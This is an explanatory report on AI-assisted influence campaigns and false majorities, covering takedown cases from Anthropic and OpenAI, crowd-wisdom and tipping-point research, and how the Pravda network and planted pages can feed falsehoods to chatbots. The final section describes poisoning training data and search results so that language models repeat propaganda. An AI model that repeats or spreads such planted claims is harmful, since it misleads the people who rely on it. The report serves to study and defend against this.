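OpenAI and Anthropic both use the Breakout Scale, a six-category scale from the Brookings Institution, to measure how far a campaign's material has spread. In Category One, the campaign is active on one platform and real people hardly pick up its material. In Category Two, it is active on several platforms, but there is still little or no sign that real people spread the material. In Category Three, there are some signs that the material has reached real people on several platforms.

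The higher categories are for campaigns that spread beyond social media. In the original 2020 scale, Category Four requires coverage in mainstream media, and Category Five requires a celebrity, politician or other prominent person to amplify the message. Category Six requires a policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence.

No operation in OpenAI's first report on influence operations, in May 2024, rated above Category Two, according to The Decoder. The operators had already used AI for most of the tasks seen in later cases, such as writing comments and articles, inventing names and biographies, translating, and fixing code, as OpenAI explained at the time. That August, an Iranian operation that wrote about Gaza and the US election candidates was also rated Category Two, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Disrupts Iranian Influence Operation That Used ChatGPT*. The Iranian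 posts from 2025 that drew 150 to 350 views were rated Category One.

These ratings are based on where material appeared and don't measure whether it changed anyone's mind. A government's denial can raise a campaign's rating even if everyone believes the denial.

### Nine operations that used Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its nine influence cases all involved Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic rated eight of them.

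| Operation | What the AI did | What people did | Audience | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian operative in the Central African Republic | Wrote radio scripts, posts and staff contracts, and scored employees' articles | Chose the topics and talking points, and ran the broadcasts | Listeners to a local FM station, Telegram users and readers of local news | 4 |
| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Wrote or rewrote articles in about 20 languages | Set up about 70 fake news sites and over 300 X accounts | Little sign of real readers | 2 |
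| Turkish technology company, targeting Malaysia | Built tools to target voters and run fake accounts, and rewrote news | Sold the platform and chose whom to promote or smear | About 1,000 fake accounts, with no sign of spread to real communities | 2 |
| Staff and contractors of Russian state media | Wrote articles, captions and voiceover scripts | Chose the sources, edited and published | Existing audiences of outlets such as Sputnik and RT | None given |
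| Three Iranian propaganda institutions | Wrote campaign plans, manuals, personas and posts | Ran a content factory with dozens of activists, and paid for promotion | Channels on Iranian and international platforms | 3 |
| One operator in Bangladesh | Wrote fake news in Bengali, in batches | Wrote the software and set the themes | Several video channels, with no sign of a wider audience | 3 |
| People linked to the Iranian opposition group MEK | Impersonated an activist in live chats, and profiled people in Iran | Approved and corrected material | The activist's contacts and the group's own media | 2 |
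| One operator in Kenya | Turned talking points into batches of 50 tweets | Chose the messages and hashtags | No real audience found | 1 |
| Operation for the United Arab Emirates | Wrote briefings, human-rights reports and UN testimony | Set the mission, and funded about 300 fake influencer accounts | Several platforms, with no confirmed wider impact | 3 |

Anthropic picked these nine operations as its most notable cases, so they are probably more advanced than most such campaigns. But other campaigns might also achieve more than these did, because none of the nine used Anthropic's strongest models and the company stopped several before they could build an audience.

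The MEK case comes closest to a swarm. People linked to the MEK, an exiled group that opposes the Iranian government, shared an AI agent whose long-term memory files held approved sources, banned words and rules for managing accounts. The agent could keep producing material without someone directing each session. The operators also had it read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and discuss politics with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The system had memory, a lasting identity and the ability to hold a conversation, but people updated its memory files and a committee approved its output. It belongs somewhere between the second and third levels of the ladder from the Africa study.

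The operation in Bangladesh ran with much less human involvement, but it was simpler. A program prompted Claude for 15 headlines, 3 invented stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. Anthropic found at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which corresponds to about 100 of these batches. Another program queued the finished videos on YouTube a month or more in advance, too early to adjust them to how viewers reacted to the previous day's videos.

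This campaign also shows how rough the ratings are. Anthropic gave it a Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, though it found no evidence of an audience beyond those accounts. The French agency got a Two, although it had at least 8,913 articles, its own network of sites and hundreds of accounts.

AI-written text didn't always hide coordination, either. On 11 September 2025, the agency's sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The operators had adjusted the tone for different regions, but the timing and overlap were the kind of evidence investigators have long used against botnets.

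The company behind the Malaysian operation advertised its product as a "military-grade" system for political operations. It had election data for all 222 constituencies and a dashboard where customers could set the number of artificial views a target would get. One request was for a million views for the prime minister's account. Anyone who used such view counts to judge what Malaysians respond to would be measuring the activity of their own bots.

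The operations with the widest real reach used outlets that already had an audience. Claude helped individual employees and contractors of Russian state media produce more for their existing channels and broadcasts. A single item could still have little effect. One Telegram post that Anthropic matched to Claude's output had about 2,000 views, while other material went on air. In the Central African Republic, the operative had Radio Lengo Songo, a station founded and funded by the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. Radio is the most widely used news source across the 38 African countries in a survey that Schroeder and colleagues cite, and a thousand accounts on X would have missed most of the people this station could reach.

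Claude also helped manage the radio operation. It drafted contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and recommended which employees to keep and which to fire. When the operative asked it to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, Claude refused, and the operative switched to anonymous sources.

The operation for the United Arab Emirates aimed at a much smaller audience. It borrowed the identity of a Sudanese human-rights organisation and had Claude write testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council, without mentioning the Emirates. Anthropic describes ghost-written testimony as delivered in a live session in its list of trends, but says in its account of this case that it can't confirm the testimony reached its intended audience. If the two people did speak, they may have mattered more than the 300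 fake influencers.

### Complaints about data centres and a borrowed institute

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI called the first "Data Center Bandwagon". The people behind it probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. They had ChatGPT write comments and edit images that blamed data centres for Americans' electricity bills, and posted the results on X through accounts that were probably fake. They also used ChatGPT to help with code for managing accounts and with reports on their work. In one report, the staff planned to keep running the learning loop themselves, by testing topics, formats and audiences on Facebook.

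The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", used ChatGPT to produce short comments and cartoons criticising US trade policy. One of its operators called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. Most of the posts OpenAI found had little or no engagement, and OpenAI put the activity in Category One. OpenAI found no meaningful spread from the data-centre campaign either.

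OpenAI has an interest in both cases, because it needs data centres and because accounts connected with the second group had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. Many Americans sincerely object to the cost of data centres, and a few hundred ignored posts from China don't change that. OpenAI calls the debate legitimate and says the campaign tried to exploit existing concerns.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a campaign that put more effort into looking credible. Its main part was the International Burke Institute, a website that claimed to be an expert community in Israel. The site listed famous academics such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky, and ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that flattered Russia. According to Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, some of the listed experts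 work at the Council on Foreign Relations and had never agreed to appear on the site.

ChatGPT wrote social media posts and replies that promoted the institute, but it did not write the articles on the institute's site. OpenAI checked 36 of these articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. One was a paper on migration policy published under the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist. Copying real scholarship is easier than generating it, and the result may look more convincing. The institute's social media accounts had few followers, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 each. OpenAI placed the campaign at the lower end of Category Three.

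Follower counts can be misleading. In another case, OpenAI found an account with 17,000 followers, but its history suggested that someone had taken over an old account and renamed it.

### Why "Dark Clark" reached Category Five

Two months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign called "Dark Clark", which OpenAI rated a Five, and an Iranian one called "Bogus Bylines", which it rated a Four. Johnson (2026) writes in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that most of the campaigns OpenAI tracks get a One or a Two.

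The "Dark Clark" campaign was named after Mia Clark, the invented head of a research organisation called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The campaign mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, and it also tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. It employed people in Latin America who, as far as OpenAI can tell, carried out research in good faith and did not know they were working for Russians. They appear to have produced most of the centre's published material themselves.

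The Russian operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). They also used it to translate and edit, according to Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (2026). Other work relied on ordinary deception, such as impersonating officials, planting stories in legitimate news outlets and tricking schools into holding events that the operators could use as propaganda against Ukraine.

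Johnson attributes the high rating to fact-checks and denials from people outside the campaign, which tend to appear once a story has become too big to ignore. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the operators released a fake recording of an employee of the state water company. The speaker claimed that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off the water to La Paz, and the government denied this. Another fake recording made it sound as if the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador was insulting Ecuadorians. In March, fact-checkers at Lupa Media had examined a video claiming that Ecuador's government was secretly recruiting citizens to fight for Ukraine.

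AI contributed to this success. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT to write scripts for audio recordings and to forge leaked documents, and that some of these circulated online. But a competent propagandist could write a script for a short recording in an afternoon. The Bolivian recording worked because people in La Paz were already in a crisis and had good reason to care about their water, so a thousand variations would have added little.

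"Bogus Bylines" allows a more direct comparison, because the same operators used ChatGPT in two ways. They had it write batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which got few likes, views or replies. They also used it to polish long articles about the war between the United States and Iran and to write pitches to editors. They sent these out under the names of seven invented journalists, and about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets published or republished almost 100 of the articles. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. Few of those followers will have read any particular article, and Johnson notes that the articles often drew little reaction. Still, publication gave the operators access to an audience that their comments never reached.

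According to NPR, OpenAI found that campaigns that placed false stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*, which summarises OpenAI's findings from February 2026, reports that the impact of Russia's Rybar network depended largely on the reach and coordination of its accounts. The network used ChatGPT to draft and translate posts.

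### Fewer people for the same work

Antoniuk quotes OpenAI as saying that the two October cases "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with some of the work made easier. That description fits most of the other cases too. The Kenyan operator got 50 tweets per request, so three requests produced more than the 135 comments that Marat Burkhard had to write in a 12-hour shift at the Internet Research Agency. Anthropic estimated that the manuals and plans the Iranian institutions got would otherwise have taken a fully staffed office to produce. In a state-backed campaign that Schroeder and colleagues cite, the operators produced more articles after adopting AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility.

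Large operations still employ many people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes Chinese "cyber special operations" with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. They also ran AI models on their own computers. The main weakness in all this evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic can see how people use ChatGPT and Claude, but not how an operator uses a downloaded model. A careful team building a real swarm would have good reason to use one. Platforms and outside researchers could still notice the swarm's accounts, but if those accounts behaved as Schroeder and colleagues predict, they would be harder to spot than the French agency's articles.

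So the lack of known swarms may be partly due to limits on where investigators can look. In the campaigns they have found, AI has mainly reduced the labour needed, so the benefit depends on how short of labour the operator was. A government that already employs hundreds of people to post comments can save on wages or post more. The person in Bangladesh could run the equivalent of a small fake newsroom alone, but still had to find viewers.

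## How false majorities damage collective judgement

A false majority is the appearance that many independent people agree when one operator controls the accounts. Most of the fake accounts in known campaigns reached hardly anyone, but an operator whose accounts do find readers can create this appearance. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*, a summary of the *Science* article on swarms, names false majorities as the main danger. When people can't check something themselves, they often go by how many others believe it. This is usually sensible, because groups can judge better than their members do, but not when the others are fake.

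### Why errors have to be independent

If a dozen people guess how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006, most will be far off. But if some guess too high and others too low, averaging the guesses cancels much of the error. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked students in Zurich this question in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). The true number was 198, and the students' average was 174, calculated as a geometric mean, which suits guesses that differ by factors of ten.

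A simple identity describes how much averaging helps:

error of the group's average = average error of the individuals − diversity of the guesses

All three terms are squared distances. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 80 and 130. Their squared errors are 400 and 900, or 650 on average. The group's average guess is 105, which is off by 5, so its squared error is 25. The difference of 625 is the diversity, because each guess is 25 away from 105 and 25 squared is 625. If both people had guessed 130, the diversity would have been zero and the group would have done no better than either of them.

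Errors are independent when knowing that one person guessed too high gives you no clue about the next person. People who read the same newspaper or copy each other make correlated errors, and a crowd of them is worth less than its size suggests:

effective number of independent voices = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of people and r is the correlation between their errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The formula comes from the variance of the group's average, which measures how much that average would vary by chance. For independent guesses, it is 1/n of a single guess's variance. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1) × r, so the average is only as steady as that of a smaller independent group. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) had already shown that dependent sources are worth a smaller number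 of independent ones.

For 1,000 voices with r = 0.1, the effective number is 1,000 ÷ 100.9, or about 9.91. Doubling the crowd to 2,000 raises it only to 9.96. As *Odds Law* (2026) explains for majority votes, the effective number can never exceed 1/r, however many members the group has.

A thousand accounts that follow one operator's instructions should count as one voice at most, but readers don't know that the accounts share an operator. Suppose you have no idea whether a planned wind farm will raise electricity bills, and 20 people online say it will. If each of them is right 60% of the time and they judged independently, each one multiplies the odds by 60/40, or 1.5, so together they move the odds from even to about 3,300 to 1. If one person wrote all 20 posts, the odds should be no better than 1.5 to 1, and the posts are no evidence at all if that person would have written them whether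 or not the claim was true.

Copied slogans are at least a sign of a common origin. The swarm described in the previous section, in which a fisherman and a nurse oppose a wind farm for different reasons, would instead look like a set of independent witnesses. Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to plant the same view in communities that usually disagree, so that both sides seem to support it. Agreement between people who have little in common is normally good evidence, so manipulators have a reason to fake it.

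### A jury with twenty bots

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets out the mathematician Condorcet's 1785 theorem on majority voting. A group chooses between two options by majority, as a jury chooses between guilty and innocent. If the members judge independently and each is right more often than not, the majority is more reliable than any one member, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows.

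Take 101 people who are each right 60% of the time. A correct majority needs at least 51 correct votes, and the chance of this is

chance = sum, for k from 51 to 101, of C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k people are right. The answer is about 98%. On average 60.6 people are right, with a standard deviation of about 4.9, so the group fails only when it does about two standard deviations worse than usual.

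Adding 20 bots that always vote for the wrong answer brings the total to 121 votes. The correct answer then needs 61 votes to win a majority, and all of them have to come from the people. The chance that at least 61 people vote correctly is about 51%.

| Bots voting for the wrong answer | Correct votes needed | Chance of a correct majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 98% |
| 10 | 56 | 85% |
| 20 | 61 | 51% |
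| 30 | 66 | 16% |

Twenty bots are enough because they cancel the right answer's lead, which is about 20 votes on average (60.6 to 40.4). In a closer contest, bots need a much smaller share of the vote. If 10,001 people are each right 51% of the time, the expected lead is about 200 votes, so 200 bots, about 2% of the total, would cancel it.

Real crowds do worse than 98% even without bots, because people's errors are correlated. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) gives a formula for the error rate that remains however large the group. If each member is right 60% of the time and the leanings behind their votes have a correlation of 0.1, the majority of even a very large group is wrong about 21% of the time.

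The example also assumes that a right answer exists, which is doubtful for many political questions, and that people are right more often than not. If they were right only 40% of the time, a large group would almost certainly choose wrongly, even without bots. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that independence and competence are in tension, and that the claim that huge groups are infallible rests on premises nobody has justified.

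Above all, bots usually can't vote, so in an election they have to act by changing what people believe others think. This matters only if people notice the false majority, believe in it and then change what they think, say or do. The arithmetic applies directly where software counts accounts, as in online polls, product ratings and the likes that help decide which posts people see. It also has some bearing on public consultations that bots can flood.

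### What happens when people see each other's answers

In an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, 144 students in 12 groups of 12 answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime. They earned money for estimates close to the truth and nothing for agreeing with each other. They gave five estimates for each question. Between estimates, they saw either the group's average, everyone's individual answers or, in the control condition, nothing about the others' answers.

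When students saw other people's answers, their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's average did not become significantly more accurate. The truth also lay nearer the edge of the range of guesses. Counting outwards from the middle guess, it took roughly one more person on each side to bracket the truth than in the control condition. A government that consulted such a group would find confident people in close agreement and might easily mistake this for knowledge.

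The damage to accuracy was slight or absent. The group's error even fell a little, especially when students saw the average, but this seems to have been luck. The typical guess on the murder question was too low, but a few huge guesses had pushed the ordinary average up to 838. Seeing that average pulled students up towards the truth. The harmful effects were also weaker for easier questions.

The experiment shows how easily people lose their independence, but it didn't test a planted majority, because all the answers on display came from real students. The researchers removed four absurdly high estimates as "fun moves". Students had entered them to see how far they could shift the group's average or make the lines on the chart jump. An operator with a few fake accounts could do the same thing less obviously.

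Whether seeing other people's opinions helps or harms a group also depends on how diverse and accurate the group's first guesses are, according to *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), which models these experiments. The review *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which social interaction improved a group's performance and others in which it worsened it. Honest discussion can spread good information, whereas an operator who chooses the messages also controls which way people's opinions move.

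### How small a committed minority can be

Some judgements, such as how to greet each other or what counts as rude, have no true answer. People follow these conventions largely because others do. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested how many people it takes to overturn a convention.

Researchers recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, software paired people at random and showed both partners the same picture of a face. Partners earned money if they typed the same name for the face and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name.

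The largest minority that failed made up 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded made up 25%. When confederates made up less than 25% of a group, an average of only 6% of the other participants were using the new name by the end, compared with between 72% and 100% when confederates made up 25% to 27%. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was the difference between failure and success.

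The threshold can be well below half because someone who happens to meet several confederates in a row may switch to their name and then use it with the next few partners. In the groups with small minorities, these converts all eventually went back to the old name, but in the groups with larger ones, they converted more people before they could drift back.

Centola and colleagues stress that the 25% threshold isn't universal. In their model, it rises when people remember more past encounters. The participants also had no attachment to the old name and lost money whenever they failed to match a partner. Someone who gives up a political belief, by contrast, may lose friends and has no financial incentive to agree with strangers. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) reports estimates of the critical share from 3.5% to 40%. *Mobility, Memory,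 and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites later experiments by Andreoni and colleagues, who could predict the tipping point from measurable features of the group.

If a quarter were the right share, tipping a whole country would take many fake accounts. The snapshot of Malian Twitter mentioned in the previous section had 56,505 accounts, so an operator would have to add about 18,800 to make up a quarter of the new total. A neighbourhood forum with 300 members would take only 100. But the confederates in the experiment met everyone else regularly, while fake accounts on a real platform may meet almost nobody. The relevant share is therefore their share of the people a user actually hears from.

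### Tipping points among AI agents

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) reports a similar naming game played without any people. Each group had 24 copies of one language model, or 48 for one of the four models tested. The agents played in pairs, and each chose the letter Q or M. Both gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see only its own last few rounds. Once a group had settled on a letter, the researchers added agents that always chose the other.

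The share of committed agents needed to change a group's choice of letter ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. In a group of 48, 2% is a single agent. At 67%, committed agents had to outnumber the others two to one, so they were no longer a minority. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the letter they favoured less even without any committed agents. These results seem to reflect quirks of particular models more than a general law of tipping.

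Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may be repeating what they learned about such games in training. When they described the game to 14 models, most correctly identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating the same move as the best response to a success. They also point out that the simulation's code contains a rule favouring the last matching name.

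This objection has some force against the finding that groups agree on a letter at all, but less against the tipping points. Flint Ashery and colleagues note in their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that a model following the textbook strategy would stick with the established letter, so a minority could not overturn it. When they asked the models how many players there were, the models always answered two, so the agents were unlikely to be reproducing a known result about large populations.

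The experiment includes no humans and uses meaningless letters, so it can't show how bots affect human opinion. It is more relevant to the swarms themselves. Schroeder and colleagues warn that similar tipping effects might lead a swarm's agents to drop their designers' constraints, either by accident or because an opponent plants a few agents among them. Andrea Baronchelli worked on both naming experiments and on the *Science* article that cites them, so these sources are less independent than they look.

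### The spiral of silence

A false majority can change what people say without changing what they believe. According to Noelle-Neumann's spiral of silence theory, people fear social isolation, so they watch which opinions others express and keep quiet if their own seems unpopular. Their silence makes that opinion look even rarer, so more of its supporters go quiet. As a result, the view that dominates in public may be one that most people privately reject.

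Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019), in *Are social bots a real threat?*, simulated this process in a network of software agents. Cabrera, Ross and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of community structure on opinion expression*, explain the rules, which they also used in their own model. Every agent has a fixed opinion for or against something, a level of confidence and a threshold for speaking. In each round, the agent looks at the neighbours who are speaking and works out

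opinion climate = (supporters − opponents) ÷ (supporters + opponents)

Each round, the agent adds this number to a running score that determines its confidence. It speaks if its confidence is above its threshold and otherwise stays silent. Suppose five of an agent's neighbours speak in favour of its view and five against. The climate is 0, so the agent's confidence doesn't change. If two bots join the opponents, the climate becomes (5 − 7) ÷ 12, or −0.17, and the agent loses some confidence every round. Once it goes silent, its allies have one fewer supporter, and some of them may go silent too.

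Ross and colleagues found that in a highly polarised network, bots making up 2% to 4% of the participants could tip the opinion climate in two out of three cases, depending on their position in the network and how densely connected it was. If opinion was evenly split to begin with, the bots' side should have won about half the time without them, so the bots' added effect was modest. The best-connected agent determined the final consensus in 60% to 70% of runs, so a small group of bots had roughly as much influence as one prominent participant.

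The results also depend heavily on the network's structure. In Cabrera and colleagues' simulations of 1,000 agents, a minority view survived more easily when the network consisted of many small communities with few links between them. Their findings apply only when at least about 30% of agents hold the minority view. Below that, its supporters fall silent almost everywhere, so an operator would have little need for bots to silence them.

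Evidence from real people is weaker. Cabrera and colleagues cite research showing that what people see on social media only slightly affects their estimate of how others think. Bots also seem to have made up more than 4% of Twitter for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues report estimates of 9% to 15%, but the bots were poorly connected. In one of the studies they review, only 3% of interactions were people responding to bots, while 76% were between people. Real bots promote many causes and products, whereas all the bots in the simulation push opinion in the same direction.

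Bots with weak connections may still do harm, however. *The strength of weak bots* examines why bots' content tends to spread quickly even though bots have little direct contact with people. In models that Tsvetkova and colleagues discuss, a bot with only mild influence doesn't put off its followers or their friends, so its message can travel further than a pushier account's. Most people who hear the message would then hear it from someone they know.

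### Harms that need no changed opinion

Schroeder and colleagues also describe harms that could occur even if bots persuaded no one. They present these harms as possibilities that depend on how platforms work, and give no measurements of how common they are.

False majorities do their most direct damage through harassment. An operator could send thousands of AI personas after a journalist, politician or whistleblower, each with its own style of abuse and adjusting to how the victim responds. The attack would look like a spontaneous public reaction, and by the time investigators discover that it isn't, the victim may have withdrawn from public life. This also harms the group's judgement, because the people an operator most wants to silence are often dissenters, whose disagreement helps the group's errors cancel out.

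Readers may also accuse real people of being bots. Suppose that one account in ten is a bot and that readers can tell the difference nine times out of ten, which is a generous assumption. Among 1,000 accounts, they would correctly identify 90 bots and wrongly accuse 90 people. Someone who wants to discredit a critic can make the accusation without believing it. For this reason, some bot operators might not mind getting caught, since news that a forum is full of bots can cause as much confusion as the bots did.

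People may come to distrust everyone they meet online. In experiments reviewed by Tsvetkova and colleagues, people cooperated less, shared less and demanded more when they knew they were dealing with a machine. If they treat suspected bots the same way, real people mistaken for bots will suffer for it.

In the jury example, distrust harms people who need to learn from others more than it harms the result of a vote. A person who could trust an honest count of 101 opinions would be right 98% of the time. Someone who ignores the count and decides alone is right only 60% of the time, which matters for a personal choice such as whether to take a medicine. But if all 101 people ignore each other and then vote, the majority is still right 98% of the time, because they have judged independently.

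People tired of all this may move to private groups, which Schroeder and colleagues say can be safer and have clearer rules. In simulations by Cabrera and colleagues, separate communities also protected minority views. But people in private groups encounter fewer people who disagree with them, and outsiders can't see or correct what circulates there. Public platforms might start to rely on follower counts, verification badges and fame to rank posts, and readers might use the same signals to decide whom to trust. Celebrities and politicians would then get even more attention at the expense of ordinary users.

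### Scepticism and a return to the news

Some of this damage may correct itself. Schroeder and colleagues point to growing public scepticism about unverified content and think people may return to professional journalism, where it is clearer who is speaking and who is responsible for mistakes. Platforms also have a reason to act, because they lose money if users leave, but they would probably remove only enough bots to keep people engaged.

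A return to the news would probably make individuals better informed, but it would also make their errors more alike. As *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) explains, when all voters rely on a few imperfect sources, adding voters can't make the majority more reliable than those sources. If a country trusted only one broadcaster, its people would repeat that broadcaster's mistakes. With several outlets that had different owners and reporters, the mistakes would differ, and readers could compare the coverage. Schroeder and colleagues therefore say the benefit depends on how pluralistic, open and accessible these outlets are.

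The outlets also have to know who is writing for them. The "Bogus Bylines" articles appeared in the sort of publication that sceptical readers might well have turned to for more trustworthy information after giving up on anonymous accounts.

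## How false information reaches people through the chatbots they consult

Readers who have stopped trusting anonymous accounts may ask a chatbot instead, but chatbots can pass on falsehoods too. The model may have learned a falsehood in training, the chatbot may find one on the web while preparing an answer, or the company that runs the chatbot may have put one in its instructions. Anyone can plant text on the web, but changing the instructions requires access to the company's systems.

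### Text planted for training

Developers train language models largely on text scraped from the web. A claim that appears on ten thousand pages influences a model more than a claim that appears on ten, even if one operator wrote all ten thousand. LLM grooming means flooding the web with text so that language models learn and repeat it.

The main suspected source of this false information is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024, when it had more than 190 sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on the training of a multilingual model, cites a count of 3.6 million articles in 2024, or about one every nine seconds. By 2026 the network had nearly 300 sites, according to the news site Decode39.

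The evidence that the Pravda network publishes for chatbots is circumstantial. The network only collects material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that it covers more than eighty countries and regions and relies heavily on machine translation. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the sites seemed aimed at chatbots rather than people. The same evidence would also fit a cheap attempt to climb the search rankings, or contractors who need to show their superiors big numbers.

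Volume alone probably can't change what a model has learned about a well-covered subject. If the network's articles averaged 300 words, it published about 1.1 billion words in 2024. Developers train large models on trillions of words, so the network's share would be around a tenth of a percent at most. But the network may have written nearly all the existing text about an invented detail concerning a particular laboratory in Armenia.

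Developers can keep the Pravda network out of their training data by removing its domains, as the TildeOpen team did. The team believes it was the first to filter out state propaganda in this way. But a list of banned domains doesn't catch copies of the material on other sites, and DFRLab reports that Wikipedia contributors have repeatedly cited Pravda sites.

There is better evidence of political influence through training for governments that control their own media. A government that controls most of what people publish in a language has little need for fake websites. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom.

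### Pages planted for live search

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, then write the answer from some of the results. A planted page can therefore affect answers within hours, without any retraining, and it only has to turn up in the search for one question. This is most likely to happen in a data void, researchers' term for a topic with few credible pages.

In January 2026, the blogger lilyraynyc posted an AI-written article about a Google search update that had never happened, to test whether Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, would present it as fact (*The AI Slop Loop*). The results were alarming even to someone who already knew about the problem. The test was part of a BBC investigation, which found that misleading pages could influence AI Overviews and other major chatbots. Google has since extended its spam policies to cover attempts to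 manipulate AI answers (Ticong, 2026, *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*).

Repetition makes the problem worse if a chatbot treats it as agreement between sources. Decode39 gives the example of an invented Human Rights Watch finding that 450 Ukrainians a month were dying in the Tisza River while trying to avoid the draft. Eleven Pravda sites carried it. Like accounts run by one operator, those eleven pages should count as one source at most.

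### How often chatbots repeat the claims

The network became widely known in March 2025 through a report by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

A month later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), by a different group of researchers, reported a much lower figure. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, using four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim, and 14 of those came from Gemini. Thirty-four of the 416 answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of these used the link to support a falsehood. About ten presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports",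 which is also a concern.

The researchers object that NewsGuard published neither its full list of questions nor its scoring rules, chose obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and counted answers that repeated a claim together with answers that flagged it as disinformation. These objections are serious, but the researchers' own sample is also smaller than it looks. Its 416 answers came from only 13 questions, and ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok answered nearly the same way each time, so the answers are far from independent.

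They conclude that data voids explain the citations better than grooming does. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda sites should have turned up in answers to all kinds of questions. Instead, 14 of the 34 citations came from NewsGuard's very specific questions, and 20 came from questions that closely matched Pravda stories about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia.

This is good evidence that the network has not changed models' output in general. It doesn't rule out planting pages for live search to find. Someone has to publish the pages that fill a data void, and a network that publishes an article every nine seconds will fill many of them, whether or not it means to. The researchers accept that people may create such voids deliberately. Ordinary users should still see these falsehoods rarely, since they would have to ask a very specific question about a neglected topic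 and the chatbot's safeguards would have to fail.

A July 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard was more useful because it included ordinary search engines. The two organizations took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All six chatbots rejected that premise. Across all the questions, the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time.

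They were also less likely than search engines to leave a falsehood entirely unchallenged. On the first page of search results, the only relevant links were sometimes ones that repeated the story. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links beneath them. Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk the story more than half the time, while Google's usually succeeded. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context.

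Some failures were partial. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The caveat that there was no official confirmation appeared only in the sixth paragraph of the answer.

NewsGuard had already fact-checked all 15 stories, some of which had been around for months. The three-quarters success rate therefore applies to falsehoods that someone has had time to correct.

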